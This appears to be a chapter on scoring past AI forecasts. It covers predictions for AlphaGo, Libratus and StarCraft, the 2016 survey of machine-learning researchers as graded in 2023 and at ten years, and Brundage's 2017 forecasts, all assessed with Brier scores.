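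Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, was also cautious. He told Conn (2016), in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, that Lee was considerably stronger than Fan, but he could not confidently predict that humans would stay ahead much longer.

Most Go players expected Lee to win. Lee predicted he would win 5–0 or 4–1, according to CTV News' *Human champion confident of beating computer in ancient Chinese game*, but he was less sure how he would do a year later. In *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, a forum poll that Uberdude (2016) started in January, 71% of the 113 votes went to Lee and 20% to AlphaGo. The 20% probably overstates AlphaGo's support before the match, because some people seem to have voted afterward. Uberdude counted seven votes for the correct score of 4–1 to AlphaGo when the match ended, and the poll now has twelve.

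The online crowds did better. Just before the first game, forecasters put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 64% on Metaculus and 65% on Good Judgment Open, a forecasting platform open to anyone. Both forecasts had been fairly stable since early February. Some of the lowest forecasts on Good Judgment Open came from "superforecasters", a title for people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

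| Forecast | Chance of an AlphaGo win | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Open, all forecasters | 65% | 0.12 | −0.43 |
| Metaculus community | 64% | 0.13 | −0.45 |
| Hajin Lee | 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| Schaeffer, assuming an even-money bet | under 50% | over 0.25 | below −0.69 |
| One superforecaster | 8% | 0.85 | −2.53 |
| Another superforecaster | 5% | 0.90 | −3.00 |

The superforecaster who gave AlphaGo a 5% chance argued in a comment thread on Good Judgment Open that AlphaGo had been well below Lee's level in October, because it had lost two games to Fan, who would be lucky to win one even game in ten against Lee. The forecaster added that chess computers had taken nine years to go from beating an International Master to beating Kasparov, while AlphaGo had only five months to improve. The forecaster also gave Lee a 65% to 75% chance of winning all five games.

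This was a sensible estimate of AlphaGo's strength in October, but DeepMind had kept improving the program. Another user asked why DeepMind would choose a date in March and offer $1 million if it expected to lose. The superforecaster gave this little weight, but it was some of the only public evidence about how strong AlphaGo had become since October. The American Go E-Journal (2016) reported that professional players had been studying the games against Fan since January. Those games were months out of date, so the professionals also lacked good evidence of AlphaGo's current strength.

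The 8% forecast may not have been entirely sincere. In another thread on Good Judgment Open, the forecaster agreed that betting on Lee at 3:2 odds would be a "no-brainer" at that probability, but declined to bet. They added that the site was technically a game and that part of the 8% was "playing the game". A ranking, like a winner-takes-all prize, can reward extreme forecasts.

AlphaGo's win is strong evidence against forecasts that gave it a 5% chance or less, but one match cannot show that 65% was the right probability. Its real chance could have been 90%, which would mean the crowds were too cautious, or 40%, which would mean they were lucky.

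### Could Lee win one of the last three games?

After two losses, Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* drew 73 forecasters, who settled on 25%. If Lee has the same chance q in every game and the games are independent, then

1 − (1 − q)³ = 0.25

which gives q = 9%. Lee won the fourth game, so the 25% forecast has a Brier score of 0.56. The baseline score was −109, close to the −100 that a constant 25% would have earned. One such miss doesn't make the forecast unreasonable.

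The forecast before the match gave AlphaGo a 64% chance of winning, which corresponds to a chance of about 58% in each of the five games if the games are independent. On that assumption, Lee would have had about an 80% chance of winning at least one of any three games. The fall from 80% to 25% after two games shows that forecasters had been unsure how strong AlphaGo was and learned more from each game.

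It is possible to check how far two games should move someone. Suppose a forecaster starts with no idea of AlphaGo's chance of winning a game and treats every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After AlphaGo has won n games in a row, the probability that it also wins the next three is

(n + 1) / (n + 4)

With n = 2 this is 3/6, so Lee would have a 50% chance of winning at least one game. The Metaculus forecasters gave him a much lower chance. They may have overreacted, but they had information that this formula ignores, including expert commentary on how the games had gone. In a memo written with the score at 2–0, Lynn described the shock among Go players and quoted Lee as "nearly speechless" after the second defeat.

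### Could any human still win in 2017?

Lee's win in the fourth game left open whether the strongest humans could still win games against AlphaGo, or even a match. Between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, a new version called Master played professionals online and won 60 games in a row. In May 2017 it faced Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match.

With n = 60, the same formula gives AlphaGo a 61/64 chance, or about 95%, of winning all three games of that match, and Ke Jie about a 5% chance of winning at least one. This calculation was made after the match, and 5% may be a little low because the online games were faster than the match games. AlphaGo won 3–0. Ke Jie lost the first game by only half a point, but the margin is weak evidence of how close he came to winning, because AlphaGo was designed to maximize its chance of winning, regardless of the margin.

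Schaeffer's accuracy depends on who belongs to "the true top echelon", his phrase for the opponents who would count. If Lee does, AlphaGo needed less than two months to do what Schaeffer thought might take a year or two. If only the top-ranked player does, it needed 16 months, which is within his range.

### Were forecasters surprised?

DeepMind's Hassabis wrote in March 2016 that AlphaGo's win came "a decade earlier than many predicted", and he repeated the claim in almost the same words in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026). *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and reinforcement learning, also states that experts in computer games had thought even grandmaster play was at least ten years away.

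Some people had expected computer Go to take about another decade. Rémi Coulom said "maybe ten years" in 2014. Toby Manning, who refereed the match against Fan and had expected Fan to win, told Nature that Go players thought professional level was about ten years off. If that meant 2025 or 2026, the forecast was at least ten years too late, since AlphaGo beat Fan in October 2015. Francesca Rossi of IBM told Conn that AI researchers "did not expect this to happen so soon".

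Before AlphaGo's win, many experts said that Go would take another decade, but nobody had surveyed experts systematically, and there is no evidence that this was the typical expert's view. Some expected a shorter wait. Michael Bowling, who developed a program that essentially solved one form of poker, said in early 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in program strength and predicted that programs would overtake humans in four years, which was one year too early. The Metaculus forecast of about 27% for 2016 also implies a much shorter wait than ten years.

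The result of the match against Lee is a separate question, and people later confused the two. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about whether AI advances gradually or in sudden jumps. Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee, and that he had agreed at the time. A reader checked the records and replied that forecasters on Good Judgment Open had given AlphaGo a 65% chance, and those on Metaculus 64%.

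Yudkowsky answered that he had meant superforecasters in particular, not everyone on those sites. As an example he linked to the thread with the 10% forecast that later became 5%, though he said his memory might be wrong. The thread shows that at least one superforecaster was even more confident in Lee than Yudkowsky remembered, and the forecast of 8% came from a second. Two forecasters are too few to show what superforecasters believed as a group, and nobody in the exchange gave an average. Another reader suggested that Yudkowsky was remembering the 20% from the earlier Metaculus question, which was about beating any professional.

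One commenter thought the mistake did not matter to the argument, because the jump on that earlier question still showed that AlphaGo had surprised forecasters, whichever match caused it. Others pointed out that the question covered only 2016. Someone who was sure that a program would beat a professional by 2020 could reasonably have given 25% to 2016 and then jumped to 90% in January. The jump shows that the news was important, but we would need forecasts of the date to say how many years early it came, and this question did not collect them.

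Christiano thought AlphaGo beat Lee only slightly ahead of schedule, given how fast Go programs had been improving, and that the bigger departure from the trend came afterwards. He estimated that AlphaZero, a successor from 2017, was about 3,200 rating points above the best program of 2012. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress in five. After allowing for extra hardware and flaws in the ratings, he guessed that AlphaZero was about ten years ahead of the trend. Yudkowsky suspected that someone looking back could choose a measure that made progress look smooth. Christiano replied that his graph of the trend dated from 2014. The forecasts for the Lee match cannot settle this disagreement, because they concerned only who would win, not how much stronger than humans the program would become.

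## The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, scored after seven and ten years

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey, begun seven weeks after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, that asked machine-learning researchers what would come next in AI. The team, led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, wrote to all 1,634 authors it could identify from the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main meetings in the field. Of these, 352 (21%) answered between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The team published the results for every task, so the answers form a complete set, unlike the scattered remarks of earlier decades.

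### What the researchers were asked

The survey covered 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Each respondent saw four, chosen at random, so a typical task got about 40 answers, though StarCraft got only 24. The survey took about 12 minutes and asked for best guesses, so nobody had time to study a task before answering.

The team asked some respondents how many years it would be until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and asked the others for the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to, whether or not any lab would.

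Eight of the tasks are about games and three are about images or video. The table shortens the task descriptions from AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*. The numbers are medians from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The middle columns show years from mid-2016, and the last column comes from respondents who got the other wording.

| Task | 10% | 50% | 90% | Chance within 10 years |
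|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go: beat the best players after training on no more games than they have played | 3.5 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 10% |
| StarCraft 2: beat the best players at least half the time, seeing only video of the screen | 2 | 5 | 10 | 70% |
| Random game: play a randomly chosen computer game about as well as a human novice, after less than 10 minutes of play | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25% |
| Angry Birds: play new levels better than the best human players | 2 | 4 | 6 | 90% |
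| All Atari games: outperform professional game testers, with no game-specific knowledge | 5 | 10 | 15 | 50% |
| Half of Atari games: outperform human novices after 20 minutes of training play, with no game-specific knowledge | 2 | 5 | 10 | 40% |
| Explaining moves: for any game a machine plays well, explain its moves so that a layman finds the account concise and complete | 5 | 10 | 15 | 30% |
| Poker: play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 1 | 3 | 5.5 | 70% |
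| Grouping: sort images of unfamiliar objects into classes, after training on entirely different classes | 2 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 50% |
| One-shot labeling: see one labeled image of a new object, then recognize it in real scenes as well as a typical person | 4.5 | 8 | 20 | 25% |
| New camera angle: build a 3D model from a short video, good enough to make a realistic video from a very different angle | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50% |

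### The Go question is not about AlphaGo

Respondents to the Go question were forecasting when a program could beat the best players after playing about 2,000 times fewer games than AlphaGo. According to the question, AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had probably played 50,000 in his life. The answers therefore can't be compared with the forecasts that Coulom, Hsu and others made of AlphaGo's win. Someone who sees only a short label such as "Go" could wrongly conclude that experts in 2016 still thought a computer was years from beating the best players, just after one had done so.

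The answers to this question also depended heavily on its wording. Respondents who gave dates put the 50% point 8.5 years away, around the end of 2024. Those who gave probabilities said 10% within 10 years, 25% within 20 and 60% within 50, which puts the 50% point in the late 2050s if the chance rises evenly between years 20 and 50. Grace and colleagues combined the two groups by fitting a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves, which put the 50% point 17.6 years away, in early 2034.

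For nine of the eleven tasks, people asked directly for the chance of success within ten years were less optimistic than people asked for dates. The two groups agreed on the other two, the all-Atari task and the new camera angle. In 2016 nobody knew which wording would give better forecasts.

### Levermore's score in February 2023

Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, scored the answers from respondents who had given dates. A task is feasible if a lab could finish it within a year, so he counted a task as feasible at a given date if somebody had publicly done it no more than a year after that date. He therefore compared what AI had done by February 2023, about 6.5 years after the survey, with the forecasts for 5.5 years.

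He judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had been met and estimated that the experts had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21, somewhat better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. It would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.26 or 0.27, as his post gives both figures) or to come 1.5 times sooner (0.29). He concluded that the experts had been about right on the overall speed of progress. AI had moved faster than they forecast in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

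To get a probability for 5.5 years, Levermore rounded down to the last of the three points that had passed. If a task had a 10% chance at 3 years and a 50% chance at 10, he treated the forecast as 10%, and he also treated anything lower as 10%. The fourth column below shows scores for the tasks about games, images and video under the same rule. The last two columns instead use a probability that rises evenly from point to point.

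| Task | Met by February 2023? | Forecast, rounded | Brier score | Forecast, rising evenly | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go with few games | no | 10% | 0.01 | 26% | 0.07 |
| StarCraft 2 | no | 50% | 0.25 | 54% | 0.29 |
| Random game | no | 10% | 0.01 | 14% | 0.02 |
| Angry Birds | no | 50% | 0.25 | 80% | 0.64 |
| All Atari games | no | 10% | 0.01 | 14% | 0.02 |
| Half of Atari games | no | 50% | 0.25 | 54% | 0.29 |
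| Explaining moves | yes | 10% | 0.81 | 14% | 0.74 |
| Poker | yes | 90% | 0.01 | 90% | 0.01 |
| **Average, games** | | | **0.20** | | **0.26** |
| Grouping | yes | 50% | 0.25 | 70% | 0.09 |
| One-shot labeling | no | 10% | 0.01 | 21% | 0.05 |
| New camera angle | yes | 10% | 0.81 | 14% | 0.74 |
| **Average, images and video** | | | **0.36** | | **0.29** |

The choice of method hardly affects the score across all 32 tasks, which is 0.21 with rounding and 0.22 with evenly rising probabilities. But rounding made the game forecasts look better than they were. The experts gave Angry Birds a 90% chance within six years, just beyond the cut-off, so their most confident mistake was counted as a 50% forecast. A 50% forecast scores the same whether or not the task was achieved, so the verdict on Angry Birds had no effect on the overall 0.21. Without rounding, the game forecasts scored slightly worse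 than a constant 50%.

The evenly rising probabilities add up to about 3.5 expected successes for the eight game tasks and about one for the three image and video tasks. Two tasks in each group had been achieved. These are small numbers, but the game result fits Levermore's remark that games had gone more slowly than expected.

### Did the experts know which tasks were easier?

The experts expected about the right number of successes, but varying their forecasts from task to task added very little accuracy. Someone who expected nine successes but had no idea which, and so gave each of the 32 tasks a 28% chance, would have had a Brier score of 0.22, practically the same as the experts'.

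Levermore was more positive. He shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, got a score of 0.31, and took this as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would progress fastest. But he reported only one shuffle, and it scored worse than average. With his rounding, all possible shuffles average 0.27, and about one in nine scores at least as well as the real forecasts.

The result of shifting all the dates also depends on the rounding. With a minimum of 10% for every forecast, the published medians give scores of 0.24 for the later dates and 0.25 for the earlier ones. The original dates still do best, but by a smaller margin than in Levermore's figures.

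### How the judges differed

In June 2023, Alexander graded the same list in *Through a Glass Darkly*, with the help of other judges. He compared each 50% date with the year AI first did the task, and counted six forecasts that were too early and six that were too late. He called the accuracy "mind-boggling".

The two gradings agree on 31 of the 32 tasks, differing only on the high-school history essay, which Alexander counted as met in 2023 but Levermore did not. The gradings weren't fully independent, because Alexander had commented on a draft of Levermore's post. Levermore had at first counted StarCraft as met and explaining moves as unmet, but he reversed both after the discussion. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar had outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but it had not shown that it could beat the very best, and it didn't work from video of the screen.

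Some short labels also misdescribed the tasks. Levermore's table labels the camera-angle task "Generate video from a photograph", which is a different problem. Alexander's table describes the all-Atari task as beating the best human players, although the questionnaire requires only better scores than professional game testers. DeepMind's Agent57 passed the usual human reference scores on a standard set of 57 Atari games in 2020, so a judge who followed the questionnaire could reasonably have counted that task as met, depending on what "all Atari games" includes.

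The verdict on the new camera angle is also uncertain. Alexander's table for the 2016 survey lists the task as achieved in 2021, but his table for a later survey with the same question lists it as unmet. Because there are only three image and video tasks, reversing this verdict lowers their score under Levermore's rounding from 0.36 to 0.09.

Counting the task of explaining game moves as unmet would also lower the game score from 0.20 to 0.10. This task is hard to judge because the wording requires an explanation that "feels" concise and complete to a layman. Read literally, a chatbot can meet that requirement by giving a convincing account of a chess program's move, even with no information about how the program chose it. If the explanation must also be true, the requirement is much harder to meet.

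Alexander found only one case, Angry Birds, in which the experts had been 90% sure and wrong. But by June 2023, the date by which they were 90% sure AI would succeed had passed for only three of the 32 tasks: poker, grouping unfamiliar objects, and Angry Birds. Three cases are too few to say much about the experts' calibration.

His count of six forecasts as too early and six as too late was also premature. Many of the 50% dates fell in 2026, so those forecasts could not yet have proved too early in 2023.

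### Angry Birds

In Angry Birds, the player catapults birds at towers of wood, stone and ice to destroy all the pigs sheltering in them. Researchers have held an annual competition for Angry Birds programs since 2012, with the long-term goal of beating the best human players on new levels. The survey question named this competition for context.

Respondents thought it was among the easiest tasks on the list. Those who gave dates put the chance of a win at 50% by mid-2020 and 90% by mid-2022. The combined median in the paper by Grace and colleagues was three years, or mid-2019. The researchers who build the programs have cited the survey as predicting a win by around 2022, which is the 90% date.

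Forecasters outside the field were even more optimistic. On Metaculus, 70 forecasters answered *Will AI defeat human in the 2017 Angry Birds challenge?* (2016), and their final community forecast was 60%. The AI did not win, and the community's baseline score was −42.6, about what a constant forecast of 63% would have received. The experts who gave dates had predicted only a 10% chance by mid-2018, but they were forecasting a win over the best players, and the challenge may have been easier.

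The competition's organizers were still hopeful in July 2019, when Renz, Ge and colleagues (2019) asked in *AI meets Angry Birds* whether AI could beat human players that year. It did not. In December 2022, a few months after the experts' 90% date, the blog post *Angry AI Birds* (2022) quoted a statement on the competition's website that none of the best programs "comes close to good human players" and that no deep-learning program had reached the semi-finals.

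Wolter, Haase and Kirsch (2023), in *AI Birds*, were blunter and wrote that programs had not even beaten average players. Wolter's group at the University of Bamberg develops BamBirds, which had won the competition three times, so they had no obvious reason to play down the programs' abilities. They give several reasons why the game is hard:

- A program sees only screenshots, and has to locate the slingshot to within a few pixels or the shot fails.
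- The game conceals its physics, so the program has to estimate quantities such as weight and friction by watching what happens.
- Small errors in those estimates grow quickly when a large structure collapses. In 2016 a program that relied on simulating the physics outscored BamBirds in the quarter-final by 470,940 to 280,390, but lost the final, where the levels were more complex, by 288,720 to 451,250.
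- The order of shots matters. In one level the player has to waste the first bird, because using it on the obvious target makes the level impossible to finish with the second.

Progress was also slow. In the 2021 final, the 2019 version of BamBirds, with one setting changed to make it explore more, beat the new version. The new version had beaten it in the previous round, so luck played a part, but two years of work had not produced a clear improvement.

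The most recent test, *DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025), gave 17 general-purpose AI models a set of physics games, including 34 levels of Angry Birds. The models received a screenshot and wrote a command with an angle and a power for each shot. Xu and colleagues found that even the best models had trouble using knowledge of physics for precise control. This is weak evidence about December 2026, because the models date from mid-2025 or earlier and nobody had trained them for the game. Still, no published result shows a program beating the best human players, so on the public record the experts' 50% date is already more than six years too early.

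### Could a leading lab have done it?

The experts can reasonably be defended on Angry Birds, because they were forecasting what a leading lab could do if it tried, and there is no sign that one seriously did. The teams in the competition were small, and much of the work on BamBirds came from student projects. Their failures show that the task was harder than it looked, but DeepMind might still have been able to do it in a year.

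*Deep Q-Network for Angry Birds* (2019) describes a deep-learning program that learned to estimate how many points each shot was worth. In the competition it solved three of eight new levels, the best result by any neural network up to 2018. The only other neural-network entry solved one. According to Wolter and colleagues, the program had trained on about 115,000 situations, and collecting many more is hard because the game's interface runs in real time and a single level can take two or three minutes.

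A rich lab could have got around that limit. By running 1,000 copies of the game at once and recording one situation per level, it could have collected 115,000 situations in about six hours. It could also have built a faster imitation of the game for training. The survey question allows either method, because it requires only that the program play new levels better than the best people. Given what DeepMind had achieved in Go, it is plausible that a determined effort would have succeeded by 2022. But Angry Birds differs from Go because its physics is hidden and its structures collapse chaotically, while a Go program can work out the exact result of every move.

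We can turn this doubt into a number. A 90% forecast has a Brier score of 0.01 if the task was feasible and 0.81 if it was not. If r is the chance that a top lab could have done it, the expected score is

0.01r + 0.81(1 − r) = 0.81 − 0.8r

This is below 0.25 only if r is more than 70%. So a reader who thinks there is, say, a 60% chance that a leading lab could have won at Angry Birds should still conclude that the experts would have done better to say 50%.

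The same defense applies to other unmet tasks. A lab has little reason to limit a Go program to 50,000 games when it can have as many as it wants. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that the program Ataraxos beat a four-time world champion at the board game Stratego 15–1, with four draws, after playing 163 million games against itself, more than the questionnaire's estimate for AlphaGo. The result shows that game programs still learn from far more games than people do, but it doesn't show that they need to.

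If judges accepted this argument for every task that no leading lab had tried, a forecast that something would be feasible could almost never be proved wrong. The argument can also only change a task from unmet to met, never the reverse. Progress in games may also have seemed slow because leading labs could have done more of these tasks but were working on something else.

### The ten-year mark

Mid-2026 was ten years after the survey, so the answers of respondents who were asked for a ten-year probability can now be scored too. Some verdicts are not final, because a task counts as feasible in mid-2026 if a leading lab could have finished it by mid-2027. A success in the next few months would still count.

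Several of the 2023 verdicts may also be out of date, because AI has since improved a great deal, especially at understanding images and playing unfamiliar games. The table therefore gives the Brier score for both possible outcomes. It uses Levermore's rounding for the respondents who gave dates.

| Task | Chance by mid-2026, from dates | Score if feasible / if not | Chance by mid-2026, asked directly | Score if feasible / if not |
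|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go with few games | 50% | 0.25 / 0.25 | 10% | 0.81 / 0.01 |
| StarCraft 2 | 90% | 0.01 / 0.81 | 70% | 0.09 / 0.49 |
| Random game | 50% | 0.25 / 0.25 | 25% | 0.56 / 0.06 |
| Angry Birds | 90% | 0.01 / 0.81 | 90% | 0.01 / 0.81 |
| All Atari games | 50% | 0.25 / 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| Half of Atari games | 90% | 0.01 / 0.81 | 40% | 0.36 / 0.16 |
| Explaining moves | 50% | 0.25 / 0.25 | 30% | 0.49 / 0.09 |
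| Poker | 90% | 0.01 / 0.81 | 70% | 0.09 / 0.49 |
| Grouping | 90% | 0.01 / 0.81 | 50% | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| One-shot labeling | 50% | 0.25 / 0.25 | 25% | 0.56 / 0.06 |
| New camera angle | 50% | 0.25 / 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 / 0.25 |

Some of the disputes do not affect the scores. Both groups gave the all-Atari task and the new camera angle a 50% chance, so those forecasts score 0.25 whether or not the tasks were achieved.

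These scores count poker, explaining moves and grouping as met, as both judges did in 2023, and Angry Birds as not feasible. The score for the forecasts from dates then depends only on StarCraft and the 20-minute Atari task. It averages 0.23 over the eight games if both were feasible by mid-2026, 0.33 if one was, and 0.43 if neither was. The direct forecasts score between 0.25 and 0.48, depending on the four open verdicts. Even with the most favorable verdicts on the other tasks, the experts did about as well on games as someone who always said 50%.

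Angry Birds has a large effect on the scores. If a leading lab could have mastered the game, the best possible scores improve to 0.13 for the forecasts from dates and 0.15 for the direct forecasts. Those scores are respectable, but reaching them requires ruling in the forecasters' favor on several tasks that nobody has publicly completed.

It is too soon to say which wording produced better forecasts of games. The dates imply that between five and six of the eight game tasks would be feasible by mid-2026, while the direct answers imply about four. If only poker and explaining moves had become feasible, the direct answers would score better by 0.30 to 0.43. If every task except Angry Birds had, the dates would score better by 0.23 to 0.43.

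The forecasts about images and video did better. Those derived from dates score 0.17, regardless of how one-shot labeling and the new camera angle are judged. The direct forecasts score 0.19 if one-shot labeling was still not feasible and 0.35 if it was. The enormous range of objects that today's image models recognize doesn't settle whether it was feasible, because a fair test needs an object absent from the model's training data. Training data drawn from much of the internet includes pictures of almost everything, so the questionnaire's example, a platypus, would no longer work as a test.

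### Timing errors

The table compares the 50% dates with the years in Alexander's grading, leaving out tasks whose status is still unresolved. The wait is measured from mid-2016. The figures for Angry Birds assume that the task was not feasible, since nobody has done it.

| Task | 50% date | Date met | Timing error (years) | Expected wait / actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | mid-2019 | 2019 | 0 | 1.0 |
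| Grouping | end of 2020 | 2021 | about −0.5 | 0.9 |
| Explaining moves | mid-2026 | 2022 | +4 | 1.7 |
| New camera angle | mid-2026 | 2021 (disputed) | +5 | 2.0 |
| Angry Birds | mid-2020 | not by December 2026 | −6 or worse | under 0.4 |

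## Poker, Atari and StarCraft forecasts, 2016 to 2023

In the spring of 2016, while Grace's team was surveying machine-learning researchers, Miles Brundage, who studies AI policy, made a forecast by extending lines on a graph. In January 2017 he posted a list of AI forecasts for that year, with a probability for each. A year later, in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018), he graded every forecast that had come due.

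### Extending the trend in Atari scores

Researchers test learning programs on a standard set of about 50 games for an old Atari console. They convert the score on each game to a percentage:

normalized score = 100 × (program − random play) / (professional game tester − random play)

If random play earns 200 points, the tester 1,200 and the program 2,700, its normalized score is 250%. The program learns each game separately, and the researchers take the median across games. The median is more informative than the mean, which a few very high scores can inflate.

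In April 2016, Brundage plotted the best mean and median Atari scores so far and extended each series with a straight line and an exponential curve. In May, he wrote that if progress was fairly predictable, the best median score would be around 190% to 250% by the end of the year.

In January 2017 Brundage added two new DeepMind results to the graph. One was near the bottom of his range and the other near the top, so he concluded that the forecast had been about right. But a year later he put the best median of 2016 at about 150%, or about 250% if researchers could tune a program's settings for each game. His 2017 forecasts counted only programs that used the same settings on every game. By that rule, the 2016 forecast was at least 40 points too high. His wording in May 2016 did not mention tuning, so the forecast was right only if tuning for each game is allowed. He gave no probability,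 so the forecast has no Brier score.

### Brundage's forecasts for 2017

Brundage extended the same Atari trends for another year. He based his other forecasts on conversations with experts, the attention a research area was getting, or his own impressions.

| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Confidence | Did it come true? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score between 300% and 500% | 80% | yes (434%) | 0.04 |
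| Best median Atari score between 400% and 500% | 60% | yes (434%) | 0.16 |
| Best mean Atari score between 1,500% and 4,000% | 60% | yes | 0.16 |
| A program matches the 2016 program A3C on Atari with 5% of the data | 70% | yes | 0.09 |
| A program scores over 120% on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | no | 0.49 |
| Mean and median over 120% on Labyrinth, a set of DeepMind test tasks | 60% | yes | 0.16 |
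| A bot that uses deep learning finishes in the top three of the annual StarCraft contest | 60% | no (fourth) | 0.36 |
| No human beats AlphaGo in a five-game match | 90% | yes | 0.01 |
| Programs beat the average person on most speech-recognition benchmarks | 60% | no | 0.36 |
| A "really impressive" result in transfer learning (using skills from one task on another) | 70% | no | 0.49 |
| No broadly human-level AI | 95% | yes | 0.00 |
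| **Average** | | | **0.21** |

Brundage reported an average of 0.22. His published sum has a twelfth term, for a sub-prediction about which methods would help with transfer learning. He had written that he was leaving this sub-prediction out, but the sum includes it as a miss.

Either average is only a little better than the 0.25 he would have scored by always saying 50%, and Brundage found the result humbling. But his probabilities were reasonable. They implied that between seven and eight of the eleven forecasts would come true, and seven did. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave the same probabilities would expect an average of 0.19. The score is mediocre mainly because most of his probabilities were between 60% and 70%, which is too close to 50% for a very good Brier score.

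### Where extrapolation beat impressions

Brundage concluded that his forecasts based on measured trends had done better than those based on expert opinion or gut feeling. The three extrapolated Atari forecasts average 0.12, and the other eight average 0.25. Those eight include two that he called freebies (no human-level AI and no defeat of AlphaGo), and without them the average is 0.33.

He attributed his misses on Montezuma's Revenge and speech recognition to deferring to a small number of experts who were optimistic about AI. On transfer learning, he had taken researchers' excitement as a sign that a breakthrough was near, when they may have been excited partly because the problem was hard. All four missed forecasts were too optimistic about progress, partly, he noted, because of how he had worded them. A forecast of "over 120%" has no upper limit, so it can't turn out too low.

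The evidence for extrapolation is weaker than the averages suggest, because the results of both forecasts of the median depended on a single program, Ape-X, which used far more computing power than earlier programs. Marc Bellemare, an expert on Atari programs who helped Brundage judge the results, thought that all three extrapolated forecasts would have failed if only programs with similar computing power counted. Among such programs, the best median Brundage knew of was Rainbow's 223%. On that stricter reading, the three forecasts average 0.45 instead of 0.12, and the whole list averages 0.30, which is worse than always saying 50%.

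The original forecasts did not limit computing power, so Brundage could fairly count them as correct. But anyone who extends a trend in scores also assumes that its causes will continue, including growth in the resources used for each result. In 2017, those resources grew enough to keep scores on the trend line.

A rising median can hide very low scores on individual games. In Montezuma's Revenge, a program has to explore for a long time before it earns any points, and the methods that raised scores on most other games did not help much. A program can have a median of 434% and still score almost nothing on this game. According to Brundage, one run of a 2016 program had already scored well over 120% on it, but he did not count that result because the developers could not reproduce it reliably.

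### The odds against Libratus

In January 2017 four professional poker players began a 20-day match in a Pittsburgh casino against Libratus, a program by Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown of Carnegie Mellon University. They played heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game in which each side has hidden cards and can bet any amount. The university's previous program, Claudico, had lost a similar match in 2015.

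Sandholm told Spice (2017), in *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"*, that betting sites gave odds of between 4 to 1 and 5 to 1 against his program, Libratus. Those odds imply a 17% to 20% chance of Libratus winning. Sandholm had a reason to present his program as the underdog, but Darrow (2017), in *In Latest Man Vs. Machine Battle, the Machine is Winning*, also reported that oddsmakers favored the humans.

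Libratus won by $1,766,250 in chips over 120,000 hands, or about $15 a hand, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. The odds have a Brier score between 0.64 and 0.69 and a log score between −1.61 and −1.79. Forecasters on Metaculus and Good Judgment Open had done much better ten months earlier, when they gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of beating Lee Sedol.

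The only direct precedent was Claudico's defeat. But the public also knew that programs by Sandholm and Brown had won the last two annual computer poker competitions, and that Libratus had used about 15 million core-hours on a supercomputer to work out its strategy. Jason Les, who played in both matches, said of the new program, "I don't know what to expect." That uncertainty would have justified a probability closer to 50%.

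The match was also a much better test of skill than most contests between humans and machines. The organizers paired the professionals and dealt one of them the same cards that Libratus received against the other, which removed much of the luck of the deal. They also agreed to play more hands than in 2015. Sandholm and Brown found the margin statistically significant, so this first victory over top professionals in the game also showed that Libratus was reliably better than they were.

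In 2019 Pluribus, another program by Brown and Sandholm, beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. The experts in the 2016 survey had predicted a 50% chance that AI would win the World Series of Poker by that year.

### When would a program beat a StarCraft professional?

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. They act continuously instead of taking turns, and neither can see most of what the other is doing. After AlphaGo's win, DeepMind announced that it planned to work on the game.

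Four forecasts of the first win over a professional have dates or probabilities attached:

- Soon after the match against Lee in March 2016, Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher, guessed that it would take five to ten years. He recalled this in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* (Irpan, 2019).
- In January 2017 Brundage gave a 50% chance that it would happen by the end of 2018.
- In Wired's *Google DeepMind AI Declares Galactic War on StarCraft* (2017), David Churchill, who organized a leading contest for StarCraft bots, guessed five years. He added that many experts had said much the same about Go just before AlphaGo appeared.
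- Metaculus forecasters predicted the date of an "impressive defeat" of a professional. Their final median was 8 August 2019, and the middle half of their forecast ran from 29 January 2019 to 29 July 2020, as Metaculus' *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat of a professional* records.

DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 on 12 December 2018 and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 on 19 December (Korzekwa 2019, *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*). DeepMind kept both results secret until 24 January 2019, the day Metaculus resolved its question.

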